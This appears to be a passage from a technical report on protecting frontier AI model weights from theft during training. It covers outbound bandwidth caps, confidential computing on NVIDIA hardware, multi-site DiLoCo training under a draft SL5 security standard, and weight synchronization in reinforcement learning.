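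Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combining results inside it, and moving systems that need a lot of data into it. The protected model could also send out only an experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. Rinberg and colleagues tested a similar setup in which a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits crossed between them. On school mathematics problems that the small model had failed and the stronger one could solve, the small model got 23 percent right. But it got 19 percent right when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from the small model reconsidering its answers. A written plan carries far more than ten bits and may well work better.

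Even a well-chosen cap doesn't stop small secrets from getting out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to monitor a cluster's external links, but concludes that preventing every bit from leaking is probably futile. According to the paper, some hidden signals, such as those in message timing, would survive the proposed defences but be too slow to carry bulk data. The device also works only if the cluster has no unmonitored connections, and the paper treats ensuring this as a separate challenge.

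At 790 bytes per second, about 68 MB can leave each day, or roughly 11 million words. That is too little for the weights, but more than enough for the source code of a training program or a written account of how the developer trained the model.

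## Can hardware keep weights encrypted during training?

An outbound cap limits how fast weights can leave a cluster, but an intruder who controls a server inside it can still read them. Confidential computing aims to prevent that by keeping data encrypted outside a protected processor, proving what software is running, and shutting out even the server's administrators. Vendors already sell this protection for groups of eight accelerators, and NVIDIA says its newest racks extend it to 72. A frontier training run needs it across thousands, which nobody appears to have demonstrated publicly.

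### How one accelerator handles protected data

Protection starts with the server's main processor (CPU), because software on the CPU controls the accelerator. Recent Intel and AMD CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like an ordinary server except that the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with keys the operator's software never holds.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how an accelerator joins that protected environment. Hopper is the NVIDIA chip generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

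1. The accelerator starts up and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A key built into the chip at the factory gives it a provable identity.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware agree on a secret key by a method called Diffie-Hellman. In its basic form, each side picks a secret random number, *a* or *b*, and sends the other g^a or g^b, calculated modulo a very large prime. Both sides can then compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper who saw both messages can't feasibly do so.
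3. The accelerator signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks the report before any program can use the accelerator. A key management system can check it too, before it releases the keys to a checkpoint.
4. To send weights, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, a part of the server's memory that the accelerator can read. An administrator can also read the buffer but sees only encrypted data.
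5. The accelerator copies the weights into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts them there. Results return by the same route in reverse.
6. When the job ends, the system clears the accelerator's state and destroys the keys.

Confidential mode closes one of the routes through the management layer. The accelerator gives the server's baseboard management controller only basic health readings and disables its own hardware debugging port.

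When servers encrypt their checkpoints, 36 of the example run's 140 copies stay readable to someone who controls the machines. Confidential mode would hide those as well, as long as the links between accelerators are encrypted. Confidential mode doesn't hide the weights from the training program, so an intruder who gets code into that program can still read them.

The weights are also not always encrypted right up to the processor. An accelerator's main memory sits in separate chips beside the processor, inside the same package. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, Hopper leaves this memory unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts it. NVIDIA's white paper is less clear about Blackwell and mentions keys for GPU memory only in passing.

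### From one accelerator to a rack

The links between accelerators need protection too. Eight Hopper GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink connections between them stay unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, notes that someone who can intercept traffic at the switches may be able to read or alter it. Under FSDP, that traffic includes complete layers of weights.

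Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next generation, Vera Rubin, as a single security domain covering a rack of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

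The example run's 16,384 accelerators would need 2,048 Blackwell groups or 228 Vera Rubin racks. Larger groups help because more of the traffic stays on the fast encrypted links. In NVIDIA's 256-GPU DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, the 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts would fit in one Vera Rubin rack. If they were spread over eight-GPU servers, they would send about seven eighths of their expert traffic to other servers.

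Buyers may have trouble getting this hardware in confidential mode. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin rack is in full production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But adoption can lag well behind a chip's release. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that no cloud provider yet offered the B100, a Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode.

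### What happens to traffic between servers

The network between servers is a harder problem. Training clusters usually use GPUDirect RDMA, which accesses accelerator memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks it, so data has to go from the accelerator to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving accelerator. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in low overheads, but this finding runs against that interest.

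The paper reports a measured speed of about 10 GB per second between a CPU and one Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. More CPU threads didn't help, because NVIDIA's software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core. Elsewhere the paper gives 3.5 GB per second, against 51.6 without protection. NVIDIA's figure for a fast link between servers is 50 GB per second, so even 10 GB per second is only about a fifth of what the network can carry.

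The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark moves about 380 TB of expert traffic per step. On 1,024 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, each GPU would have to send roughly 325 GB of that to other servers. This would take 6.5 seconds at 50 GB per second and about 32 seconds at 10 GB per second. The whole step took only 33 seconds on 256 newer GPUs, so an extra 26 seconds would be a severe slowdown. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and a developer could reduce it by changing the layout, but eight-GPU protected groups still seem a poor fit for large mixture-of-experts models.

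TDISP, a newer standard, could remove the detour by letting accelerators and network cards join the protected environment directly. The CPU, the accelerator and the network card would all have to support it, and Asad and Grunseid say that the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it. For Vera Rubin racks, Tech Edition reports the manufacturer's peak figure for network encryption, 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. That speed helps only if the accelerators can send data to the network card that fast.

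Cloud customers can encrypt traffic between servers without confidential computing. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* says that distributed training usually transmits information directly related to the model, such as weights. AWS leaves the encryption off by default. It warns that encryption can make training slower and more expensive, especially for distributed deep learning, depending on how much the servers communicate, but it gives no percentage. A frontier run communicates in every step, so it would probably be among the jobs that slow down most.

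### How many attestations a restart needs

If the whole example run restarts, each of its 2,048 virtual machines and 16,384 accelerators must produce an attestation report, for a total of 18,432. Switches can add more, since NVIDIA also includes them in the attestation of Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Training of Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times in 54 days, including planned stops. At that rate, a full attestation after each stop would produce about 8.6 million reports over the same period.

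The servers can produce their reports at the same time, so the delay matters more than the total. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a confidential virtual machine takes. If the two together added one minute to each of 466 restarts, the run would lose 0.6 percent of its time. With ten minutes per restart, it would lose 6 percent, more than the example run loses to saving checkpoints.

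Many restarts could need fewer reports. The keys shared by a virtual machine and its accelerators last until the machine shuts down or the accelerator resets, so after a software crash the training program could restart inside the same protected machines. If a hardware fault affected only one of the run's 32 copies of the model and the developer restarted just that copy on fresh virtual machines, its 64 servers and 512 accelerators would produce 576 reports.

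Each server also needs to verify that it is exchanging data with genuine members of the run. If every pair of servers checked each other, 2,048 servers would need about 2.1 million checks. A central service could instead verify each server once and give it the network keys, but an intruder who controlled that service could admit their own machine, so the service would need as much protection as the key management system.

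New firmware has a new fingerprint, so the operator has to add that fingerprint to the approved list before upgrading. Otherwise the servers will fail attestation and the run won't restart.

### What the protection costs in speed

Most published measurements are of inference, when a finished model answers questions. NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of normal speed with protection on. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with and without protection on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

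| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, with a standard package as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights | 11% |
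| Training the 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit | 24% |

Software caused the worst inference slowdowns. After each token, the server reads the result back from the GPU. Normally this overlaps with the next step, but in confidential mode the copy forces the GPU to wait. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed almost all of the slowdown.

Training slows down more because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed the links between GPUs, while calculations inside a GPU ran at nearly full speed. They attribute the entire training slowdown to the slower links.

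Slower links don't seem to be the whole explanation. If encryption cuts link speed by a fraction *b*, and communication takes a share *f* of each step, the step time increases by a fraction *f* × *b*/(1 − *b*). The largest loss they measured for bulk transfers was about 18 percent, which gives *b*/(1 − *b*) = 0.22. A 13 percent slowdown would then require communication to fill about 60 percent of the step, which seems high for eight GPUs on fast links. Slower links alone couldn't cause the 24 percent slowdown even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate. The delay on small messages between GPUs, which rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, may also contribute.

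At 11 to 13 percent overhead, a 54-day run would take 60 or 61 days, or the developer would need roughly 1,800 to 2,100 more accelerators to finish on time. But a test on one server is weak evidence for a run on 2,048, because it included no traffic between servers, where the bounce-buffer path is much slower than the network. Published measurements of confidential training appear to cover only single servers.

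Encryption should barely slow checkpointing. Each accelerator in the example run holds about 730 MB of a 12 TB checkpoint, and moving that share to the CPU takes 0.07 seconds at 10 GB per second or 0.2 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. The slowdown would be much larger for developers who keep the main weights and running averages in the server's ordinary memory. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark has 32 GB of this data per GPU, so moving it in and out at 10 GB per second would add over 6 seconds to each step, compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 seconds NVIDIA reports for its unprotected system.

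### How protection gets in the way of debugging

Confidential mode also removes some of the tools engineers use to speed up training. NVIDIA turns off performance counters, which record a chip's activity in fine detail, because an intruder could use them to infer what the chip is processing. A development mode keeps the encryption and restores the counters, but it is unsuitable for protecting real weights, so engineers would have to find performance problems on a test model and hope that the main run behaves the same way.

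Attestation covers only the software present at startup, so it does not cover commands an engineer runs later through live access. An intruder who controls the scheduler could use the same gap to start an extra program inside an approved virtual machine. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, note that Confidential Containers, a widely used open-source system, disables remote commands in its production settings for this reason.

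Their own system tries to restore interactive work without losing the protection. Engineers type commands into one part of the machine, where they see only placeholders for the sensitive data. A second part holds the real data, runs the commands and returns only what a fixed policy allows. It also produces a cryptographic proof that it followed the policy, which an auditor can check without seeing the engineers' code. Bing and colleagues report that the system slowed fine-tuning of a language model by less than 5 percent.

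The system is designed to protect training data from the people processing it. Adapting it to protect weights would require a policy that limits how much weight data it releases in total. Letting engineers see the average of a table of weights would be harmless, but repeated requests for single weights could add up to the whole model.

### Where current hardware falls short of the draft SL5 Standard

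The draft SL5 Standard is more specific about the chips than RAND's SL4 rule that keys must stay inside protected hardware.

| What the draft requires of an accelerator | What Blackwell offers |
|---|---|
| Only manufacturer-signed firmware, plus attestation | Both |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | For up to eight GPUs |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the server can't override | Isolation that depends on a protected CPU environment |
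| Signature checks on every program, down to single operations | Code verification that also depends on the CPU environment |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Protection against basic physical attacks only |
| Checks that permitted operations can't leak data in combination | Nothing equivalent |

Relying on the CPU means trusting a large and complicated component. If an attacker breaks the CPU's protection, the accelerator will accept commands from a compromised machine. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be secure even when the server isn't. Their draft requires the accelerator to revoke the server's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there.

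According to Thiergart and colleagues, Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, removes the CPU from the set of components that must be trusted. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware verifies the sequence of tasks the server submits. Checking the sequence also addresses attacks that combine permitted operations. Training steps repeat nearly the same operations, which should make their sequence easier to approve. Restarts, evaluations and changes to the run would each need their own approved sequence.

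A developer could adopt the draft's other remedy, merged programs, without the chipmaker's help, but the developer's own engineers would have to build and check them.

Physical attacks are the other large gap. The threat model in NVIDIA's white paper includes "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connection between CPU and accelerator, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's confidential CPU environments. Some teams recovered keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop such physical attacks.

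A valid attestation report therefore isn't enough unless the developer also knows where the server is and who can touch it. An attack would be much harder inside a guarded building, where the draft already requires shielded racks and two people present. The draft still calls for tamper protection on the chip itself, covering the compute cores as well as the key storage, because the data has to be unencrypted while the chip computes. A chip could respond to tampering by erasing its sensitive data.

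Many accelerators have no confidential mode. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, propose a separate security chip that sits between unprotected accelerators and the rest of the data centre. The chip handles attestation, isolation and encryption for the accelerators, which are kept in a locked physical enclosure. In tests, average slowdowns were 1.5 to 5 percent on image recognition, database and file storage workloads, none of which involve the constant exchange of data that training does. The design fits a training cluster fairly well in one respect, because a developer could put a whole block of accelerators behind the boundary and leave the links inside unencrypted. Anyone who got past the enclosure could then read the data on those links.

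There is some agreement that the gaps are worth closing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

Chipmakers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to put them in purchase contracts while a chip is still in design. They also recommend testing a sample of the delivered chips, for example by checking that the server can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. If they aren't ready by 2028 or 2029, a developer that wants SL5 would have to rely more on the building's security, the outbound cap and the people with access.

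## What happens when a training run spans several data centers?

Weights are easiest to confine when one boundary can enclose every machine that handles them. Some developers now want to train a single model across several sites, which sends training traffic over long-distance cables and puts at least one complete copy of the weights at each site.

### Why developers join sites

Training runs span several data centers mainly because a site's power supply limits how many accelerators it can run. Fressancourt and colleagues warned in 2025 that bringing enough power to individual data centers was becoming unsustainable, and suggested splitting the work between two or a few sites over private network lines.

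Large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The company's first two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A dedicated fibre network joins them and carries no general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, a Microsoft manager describes a network of sites supporting one training job. Microsoft's own post doesn't name a model trained this way, and the network also lets the company move separate jobs to wherever GPUs are free. Google has trained across sites for longer, and its 2023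 technical report on Gemini describes training the largest model across several data centres.

Chip supply is another reason to train across several sites. New accelerators don't reach every site at the same time, so a developer may have usable chips of different generations in different places. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary of Google's research on multi-site training, presents it as a way to use such leftover capacity.

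Few training runs need a second site just to get enough power. Microsoft's racks hold 72 GPUs and draw about 140 kilowatts each, so the example run's 16,384 accelerators would fill 228 racks and draw about 32 megawatts. A Fairwater site, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, could hold many runs of that size. A rule that keeps training at one site therefore does not limit training until a run outgrows the largest site its developer can build or rent.

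### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

In synchronous training, the sites work as one cluster and average their gradients at every step. This form of data parallelism can work over long distances, because a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre and Fressancourt and colleagues estimate that data parallelism tolerates delays of several hundred milliseconds. Tensor parallelism needs much shorter delays, so it has to stay inside each site.

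The amount of data is the bigger problem. A site can combine the gradients from its own copies, but it still has to send 4 TB per step for the example model. With 30-second steps, that is about 1 terabit per second even if the traffic is spread evenly over the step. Only a developer that has its own fibre, or uses a cloud provider that does, can count on that much capacity between cities.

### How DiLoCo lets sites train apart

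DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the sites exchange data less often. One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. Site *m* ends with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. Each site calculates its update, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends it to the others.
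4. The sites average the updates of all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to change θ. Every site continues from the new θ.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, and subtracting the average update of 0.08 would give 0.92, the same as averaging the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds part of the updates from earlier rounds, so if those rounds lowered the weight too, it ends up below 0.92. Including the earlier updates produces a considerably better model than plain averaging.

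Exchanging once every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight groups of accelerators, exchanging about once every 500 steps, trained as good a model as a synchronous run with 500 times less communication.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges a different one at each step, so the link carries a steady flow instead of a large burst. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes the newest version, which also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, collects a fragment from whichever groups are ready, applies the outer optimizer and sends back the updated fragment. A group that fails misses some rounds and catches up later.

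This also helps with hardware failures, so developers may adopt it even within one site. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight separate groups kept the hardware doing useful work 88 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent for a synchronous run that could drop failed machines and continue.

### How good the resulting models are

Published tests found little or no loss of quality, but they covered only small models. The Decoupled DiLoCo tests used eight groups and exchanged each fragment every 24 steps. A model with 5 billion weights trained this way averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for a synchronous run, and scored 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. The two methods also performed about equally well at 9 billion weights and on two small mixture-of-experts models.

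The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Douillard reports that the links between regions ran at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with synchronous methods. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the synchronous run.

Going from 8 groups to 16 on a model with 2 billion weights hardly changed the text score, but the image score worsened from 37.6 to 33.6. After fine-tuning, the 5-billion-weight DiLoCo model did better than the synchronous one on school mathematics (35.4 percent against 23.8) but worse on a hard knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). Such large differences in both directions suggest noisy tests on a weak model.

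Other groups' evidence is thinner. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly compared how well models predict text and had seldom tested them after fine-tuning. According to the Google team, Acker's version did worse than synchronous training even before fine-tuning. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which loosens the synchronization further, reports results comparable to or nearly matching DiLoCo's on models of up to about a billion weights. In the largest DiLoCo-style run the Google team cites, Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet in 2026.

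The example model is more than 100 times the size of the largest model in Google's quality comparison. The team reports that DiLoCo performs better relative to synchronous training as models and training runs grow, but nobody has published a comparison near a trillion weights.

### What separate training does to the number of copies

DiLoCo reduces traffic but multiplies optimizer state. In a synchronous run, the accelerators can share one set of main weights and running averages, which is 12 TB for the example model. With DiLoCo, each group trains independently and needs its own set, so eight groups hold 96 TB. Each group also writes its own part of every checkpoint, so each save is about 96 TB before counting the syncer's share.

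The syncer keeps its copy of the weights in the memory of servers without accelerators. Each group also copies its updated model into host memory after every step so that it can send a fragment while training continues. To protect these copies, the exchange software would have to run in confidential virtual machines, including on the syncer's servers.

Decoupled DiLoCo sends weights as well as updates over the network. The syncer returns the new weights one fragment at a time, so each group receives a complete model every 24 steps. A group that rejoins after a long failure copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy group, which would transfer another 12 TB. Under Google's idea of borrowing idle chips in distant places, every borrowed group would receive the same 12 TB. A run that keeps its weights confined could borrow only chips already inside a protected area.

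### What the draft SL5 Standard allows between sites

Thiergart and colleagues allow the wider SL5 Network to join staff offices and data centres in different cities over encrypted links, but they require each Weight Enclave to stay within one facility. A developer can have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media such as disks, with guards or other physical protection.

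For links between other parts of the SL5 Network, the draft requires at least two inline encryptors in series. An inline encryptor is a device at the edge of a facility that encrypts everything leaving and decrypts everything arriving. The two must come from different suppliers, a principle the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the Rule of Two. Data leaving the facility is encrypted at least twice, so a spy who can break only one device still sees encrypted data.

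If a state had a 5 percent chance of being able to break each device, and those chances were independent, it would have a 0.25 percent chance of being able to break both. The chances may not be independent, since two suppliers can use the same chip or software library. Using two devices also makes the link more likely to fail, because both have to work. The draft lists backup arrangements for encryptors among its open questions.

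Any enclave traffic that leaves the guarded area, even to a neighbouring building, also needs a protected distribution system, meaning cabling physically secured against tampering. Ordinary US rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic. Nobody could realistically guard 700 miles of cable this way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the fibre between the company's sites is new and some is repurposed older cable.

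The single-facility rule follows from the outbound cap, because a cap low enough to stop theft also stops the sites from training together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed using the same effect deliberately under a treaty that banned large training runs. Inspectors could restrict the bandwidth of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The chips could still run a model to answer questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger run.

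The table shows how much data each arrangement would send out of a site, assuming 30-second steps and the 790-byte cap calculated earlier for the example model.

| Arrangement | Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Average rate out of each site | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, 4 TB of gradients | 1 | 30 seconds | 133 GB per second | 170 million |
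| DiLoCo as Google tested it in 2026, 2 TB | 24 | 12 minutes | 2.8 GB per second | 3.5 million |
| DiLoCo as in the 2023 result, 2 TB | About 500 | 4 hours | 133 MB per second | 170,000 |
| Daily exchange, 2 TB | 2,880 | 1 day | 23 MB per second | 29,000 |
| Exchange through the cap, 2 TB | 84 million | 80 years | 790 bytes per second | 1 |

Compression can't close a gap of this size. The Google team reduced updates from 16 bits per weight to 4 with almost no effect on text prediction, though the average image score fell by about two points. At 2 bits, the prediction error rose by 32 percent. A 4-bit update for the example model would be 0.5 TB and would still take 20 years to send under the cap.

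### Could couriers replace the network?

Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make training across sites infeasible, or force developers to do it very differently. Their one example, which they call speculative, is that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

Moving the data is the easy part. A 2 TB update fits on one or two ordinary drives, and writing it at 5 GB per second takes less than seven minutes. Two sites would send a total of two shipments a day, or 108 over a 54-day run. Eight sites exchanging updates through one of them would need 14 a day.

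The effect on training is much less certain. At 30 seconds per step, each site would train alone for about 2,900 steps between exchanges. That is nearly six times the interval in the 2023 result and 120 times the one Google used in 2026. The longer sites train separately, the further their weights drift apart, and averaging them may then produce a poor model.

Travel time makes this worse. If a shipment takes eight hours door to door, the sites can either wait, sitting idle for a quarter of the run, or keep training and apply the update about 960 steps late. Google's tests overlapped each exchange with only two steps of training. Sites an hour's drive apart could exchange updates six times a day and match the 500-step interval, but each update would still arrive more than 100 steps late.

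Reinforcement learning may suit couriers better than pre-training does, because the model has to produce its attempts before each update. If a step took ten minutes, a day would contain only 144 steps, well under the 500 between synchronizations in DiLoCo. The comparison is loose because the DiLoCo results come from pre-training.

Daily shipments would also weaken the confinement they are meant to preserve, because they would carry 29,000 times as much data as the cap allows. A daily 2 TB exchange comes to 60 TB a month, which is 1,200 times the 50 GB that RAND would let out of an isolated network at SL5. That limit would not apply if RAND counted two distant enclaves as parts of the same isolated network.

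A developer could reduce the risk by shipping only updates instead of weights. Like gradients, updates are of little use without an earlier checkpoint and every update since, so the developer should also destroy the keys to each shipment once the other site has loaded it. Arriving drives could also carry malware, so each enclave needs to read them on a separate machine that can't run anything from them, and check the data's signature before loading it.

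### Can anyone secure a long link against a state?

The draft leaves open whether even several encryptors in series can protect long-distance links from a state. If they can, the physical-media rule might be relaxed, which would make multi-site training practical again.

There is a good case that encrypting traffic with two independently built devices can defeat wiretapping, because a spy who taps the cable has to break both. The NSA accepts layered commercial encryption for classified information. It also certifies stronger Type 1 devices for government use, which Thiergart and colleagues say may be preferable if a developer can get government help. A state could record the traffic now and hope to decrypt it years later, but a frontier model's weights lose much of their value within a few years.

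Encryption probably wouldn't slow the link much either. IOWN Global Forum's *Security PoC Report for Green Computing with Remote GPU over APN* (2026) describes a test by the Japanese telecoms company NTT, in which an AI server read its training data over a simulated long-distance optical connection. Distance added less than two seconds to a run of nearly 17 days, with or without encryption. The security features lengthened training by 47 percent, mainly because of encryption between the server's CPU and its GPU. The slowdown was far smaller in the eight-GPU tests described earlier, at 11 to 24 percent. NTT used a single GPU, and the link carried only training data, so the test is weak evidence about exchanging 2 TB updates.

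The argument against long links is that they expose the weights if another defence fails. A state might obtain the encryptors' keys, tamper with the devices before delivery or recruit someone who maintains them. Anyone who could then decrypt the traffic would get the weights at the speed of the link. Copying 2 TB takes under an hour at 5 gigabits per second and 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second. The outbound cap is meant to limit theft even when other defences fail, but a fast link has no comparable protection.

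Encryption also doesn't hide the timing and size of messages, which an intruder could vary to signal to someone watching the cable. Encryptors that send a constant stream, even when there is no data to send, would remove most of this signal, but they would have to run at full rate all the time.

Moving drives by courier may be safer than sending data over a cable, though both rely on encryption. A thief has to be physically present to take a drive, and each trip carries a fixed amount of data that two guards can watch. A tap on a cable can run unnoticed for months, and an intruder can misuse a network link from another continent.

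For SL5, the case against long links seems stronger, because a developer facing a leading state has to expect some defences to fail. RAND's SL4 rules, read strictly, would also exclude these links because they limit a protected setup to one data centre. At SL3, where the attackers are criminals and industrial spies, two encryptors on a private fibre seem reasonable if they allow a larger run.

Developers who accept the single-facility rule can still use their other sites. They could pre-train at the largest one, then ship the finished weights (2 TB) once to each of the others, with no fixed delivery date. Sites on the wider SL5 Network could prepare training data, which would need only ordinary encrypted links.

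## How do new weights reach the machines that generate training data in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning repeatedly copies the full model to additional machines, even when the whole run stays at one site, because the machines that generate the model's scored attempts need the latest weights.

### How the loop works

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

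1. Rollout workers, the machines that run the model, make several attempts at each task, such as fixing a bug in a program.
2. An automatic checker scores each attempt, for instance by running the program's tests.
3. Trainers, the machines that update the weights, compare each score with the average for the same task. They make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and the choices in below-average attempts less likely.
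4. The trainers send the new weights to the workers, a step called weight synchronization.

If two of eight attempts pass (scoring 1) and six fail (scoring 0), the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each passing attempt +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, before some rescaling.

Producing attempts takes over 70 percent of a run, according to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for which producing attempts takes 12,202 seconds per step, or 87 percent of the step. A full step therefore takes about 3.9 hours, and about six steps fit in a day. A faster generation system cut the 12,202 seconds to 8,267, which would allow nearly nine steps a day. The calculations here assume 3.9 hours per step for the example model, though a developer with more workers could go faster.

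### Why workers and trainers are usually separate

Some developers alternate training and generation on the same accelerators. Many use separate pools because the two jobs suit different software and different layouts. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites work in which software built for generation produced attempts up to 12 times faster than training software. Trainers put fewer weights on each accelerator to leave room for optimizer state and gradients. Workers need neither, and they often store each weight in 1 byte instead of 2, which shrinks the example model to 1 TB.

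That makes workers an easier target than trainers. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators has about 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, enough to hold the whole worker copy. If the developer used 4,096 accelerators as workers, 512 servers would each hold a complete copy of the model. In the pre-training layout described earlier, an intruder needed 64 servers to assemble one copy. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar real system, in which a fleet of inference machines holds full-weight replicas.

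Separate pools also let developers place workers far from the trainers. Jiang and colleagues mention running workers on idle customer-serving chips or in other data centres.

### How stale weights affect learning

If trainers wait for every attempt and workers wait for every update, some machines sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, both sides keep working, so the trainers may learn from attempts by an older version of the model. *Li²SAO* (2026) defines the policy lag as the number of versions the trainers are ahead of the one that made the attempt. If the trainers have reached version 12 and version 9 made the attempt, the lag is 3.

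An old attempt shows which choices worked for an earlier version of the model, and a large lag between versions can destabilize training. Trainers partly correct for this with importance weights. If the current model is twice as likely to choose a token as the version that chose it, that token counts double. Training for the *Motif 3* language model (2026) keeps importance weights between 0.2 and 5 and uses attempts at most one step old. The *Li²SAO* training system discards any attempt whose lag exceeds a set limit.

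Miahi and Belilovsky measured roughly how long training can continue before the workers need new weights. The longest stable interval was eight training steps for three models and four for another. None of the models had more than 7 billion weights, so these limits may not hold for a frontier model.

Long attempts make the lag worse, because several new versions may come out before a worker finishes one attempt. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes replacing the weights in the middle of an attempt and letting the new version finish it. In a test on a 7-billion-weight model, these mixed attempts stayed closer to what the newest version would have written than attempts made entirely by an older version did. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) uses the same technique and reports that it was critical for training on long texts. The technique requires no stored copies, but it works only if every worker can receive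 each new version almost immediately.

### How to move the full weights

The simplest method uses files. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages: the trainers export a snapshot, a second process converts it to the workers' layout, and each worker loads the result. For the example model, each update creates a 2 TB snapshot and a 1 TB converted copy, which adds up to 18 TB a day. These copies accumulate unless someone deletes them. Encryption helps protect them from a thief with access to the storage system, but all 512 worker servers need the keys to the complete model. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), a post by a group that develops inference software, puts the time for a disk-based update of Kimi K2's 1 TB version at several minutes.

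A broadcast updates the workers without using files. The trainers reassemble each matrix from its pieces, convert it and send it to all the workers over the fast network. LMSYS reports that this takes about 50 seconds. Moonshot's open-source tool, *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), takes about 20 seconds to update a trillion weights across thousands of GPUs.
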